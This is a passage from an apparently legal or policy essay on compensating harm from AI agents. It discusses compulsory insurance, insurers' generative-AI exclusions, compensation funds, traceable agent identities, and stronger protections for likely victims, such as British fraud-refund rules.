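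Compulsory insurance would solve the incentive problem in the example if the insurer could see whether the user had taken the precaution. The premium would be $500 without the precaution and nothing with it, so the user would spend the $100. If the insurer couldn't tell, it would charge the same premium either way, and the user would lose even the original $20 incentive to take care. Shavell proved that compulsory insurance can reduce care in this way.

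An insurer usually can't tell whether an assistant on a home computer still has its constraints. It could ask for proof that approval prompts were on, but the owner could turn them off a minute later. Reliable checks would require software that reports what the assistant does, which would defeat the purpose for a therapist who runs it locally to keep patients' notes private. Enforcing a duty to insure would also require the government to learn who runs such assistants. The duty is easier to enforce for cars because they use public roads and carry number plates.

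A less intrusive rule would require insurance only where an agent does something risky in public, such as trading for clients or managing other people's accounts, so it would cover the accountant but not the novelist. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that requirements like these may still wrongly keep people with few assets out of an activity. For example, a rule that every developer must hold $500 million would exclude a careful start-up whose expected harm was only $10,000.

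Insurers are reducing their cover for AI. In January 2026, an industry body that writes standard policy forms introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in commercial liability policies. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that one excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and a third applies to harm from a company's products and finished work. The insurer Berkley has a broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes.

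Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes a definition of generative AI that includes any trained system able to create text, images, audio, video or code. The definition has no exception for models that run locally. If a small firm's local agent libels a competitor, the firm's insurer could therefore refuse to pay.

Nobody knew in July how many insurers would adopt these exclusions. Older policies may still provide "silent" cover because they don't mention AI, and some insurers may cover it for a higher premium. According to the law firm Fenwick, insurers are excluding AI more often than they are expressly covering it.

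All these exclusions concern business policies. Home insurance often includes some liability cover, but mainly for injuries and damaged property, so it would seldom cover lost money or a damaged reputation. Insurers also generally refuse to pay for harm that a customer caused on purpose, so a fraudster's policy would not usually compensate the victims. No published survey appears to cover how home insurers treat accidents with personal agents.

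### Compensation funds

A compensation fund pays victims without requiring them to find or sue anyone. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, considers such no-fault schemes as one of three ways to deal with harm from agents. The other two are ordinary liability and protection from liability for companies that accept outside audits and disclose more. This trade might prevent some accidents but would leave victims of the remaining ones worse off.

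Similar funds exist for road accidents. In Britain, motor insurers pay for a body that compensates people injured by uninsured and untraced drivers. New Jersey has had a public fund for victims who couldn't collect their damages, and insurers contributed to that too. These funds can draw on premiums from millions of drivers. There is no equivalent group of insured AI users, so a fund for AI harms would need a levy on AI companies or money from taxpayers. A levy on hosted services would make their customers pay for harm from free models, while a levy on open-weight developers would bring back the problem of free releases.

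A fund would also have to decide which losses to cover. Victims usually can't prove that a scam email came from an AI model, let alone a local one, so a fund for "AI harm" would reject many honest claims and attract false ones. Compensating victims of a certain kind of crime, whatever tool the criminal used, would be simpler but would cost far more.

Payments from a fund would not make the user in the invented example more careful. The fund would pay an average of $500 for each such deployment, although a $100 precaution would have prevented the harm. It could recover money from users it found, but most would have little to recover.

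### Traceable identities for agents

An agent could carry an identifier that links its actions to the person responsible for them. Matplotlib, for example, could accept contributions only from agents whose operators had registered. This would help most after accidents, because an honest owner has less reason to hide. A criminal could omit the identifier, steal someone else's or have the agent pose as a human.

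The privacy objection is strong if every local assistant needs an identity. A government could use a register of owners to find dissidents, and a thief who copied it would learn which people had agents connected to their bank accounts. A narrower scheme would require an identity only when an agent posts publicly, spends money or contacts strangers. A trusted intermediary could hold the owner's name and reveal it only under a court order. Even then, many people have good reasons to speak anonymously, and sites might start to demand identification from humans to check that they aren't agents.

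Websites could also ask unknown agents for a small deposit. That would help compensate a victim without revealing the owner's name, but a deposit low enough for a student to afford would cover only small losses.

### Stronger defences for likely victims

Rescorla concludes that it isn't practical to stop sophisticated users from misusing open models, and that policymakers should focus on the effects of misuse. This means safer software, better checks on payments and quicker repairs after attacks. These defences protect people whether the attacker uses a local model, a hosted one or no AI.

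Mandatory refunds can compensate fraud victims even if nobody identifies the person who misused the assistant. Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most people whom fraudsters trick into making domestic bank transfers, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's bank and the recipient's bank split the cost, so both have a reason to question suspicious payments or close a thief's account. Honest customers face higher charges and more delays as a result, but they share a loss that could have ruined one person.

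Full compensation can make victims less careful. Shavell proved that no liability rule based only on the harm and on how careful each side was can give both sides the right incentives, because each would choose the right amount of its activity only if it bore the whole loss. The British rules partly address this by letting banks refuse to reimburse grossly careless customers and withhold a small part of each claim.

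Potential victims are less able to protect themselves when they lack money or equipment. A hospital with old computers may in theory be the cheapest cost avoider, because updates would cost less than an attack, but it can't install them without a budget. Public money for its security could prevent more harm than a right to sue an unknown attacker. A woman whose classmate makes a sexual image of her from an ordinary photograph could have done almost nothing to prevent it, short of never appearing in photographs.
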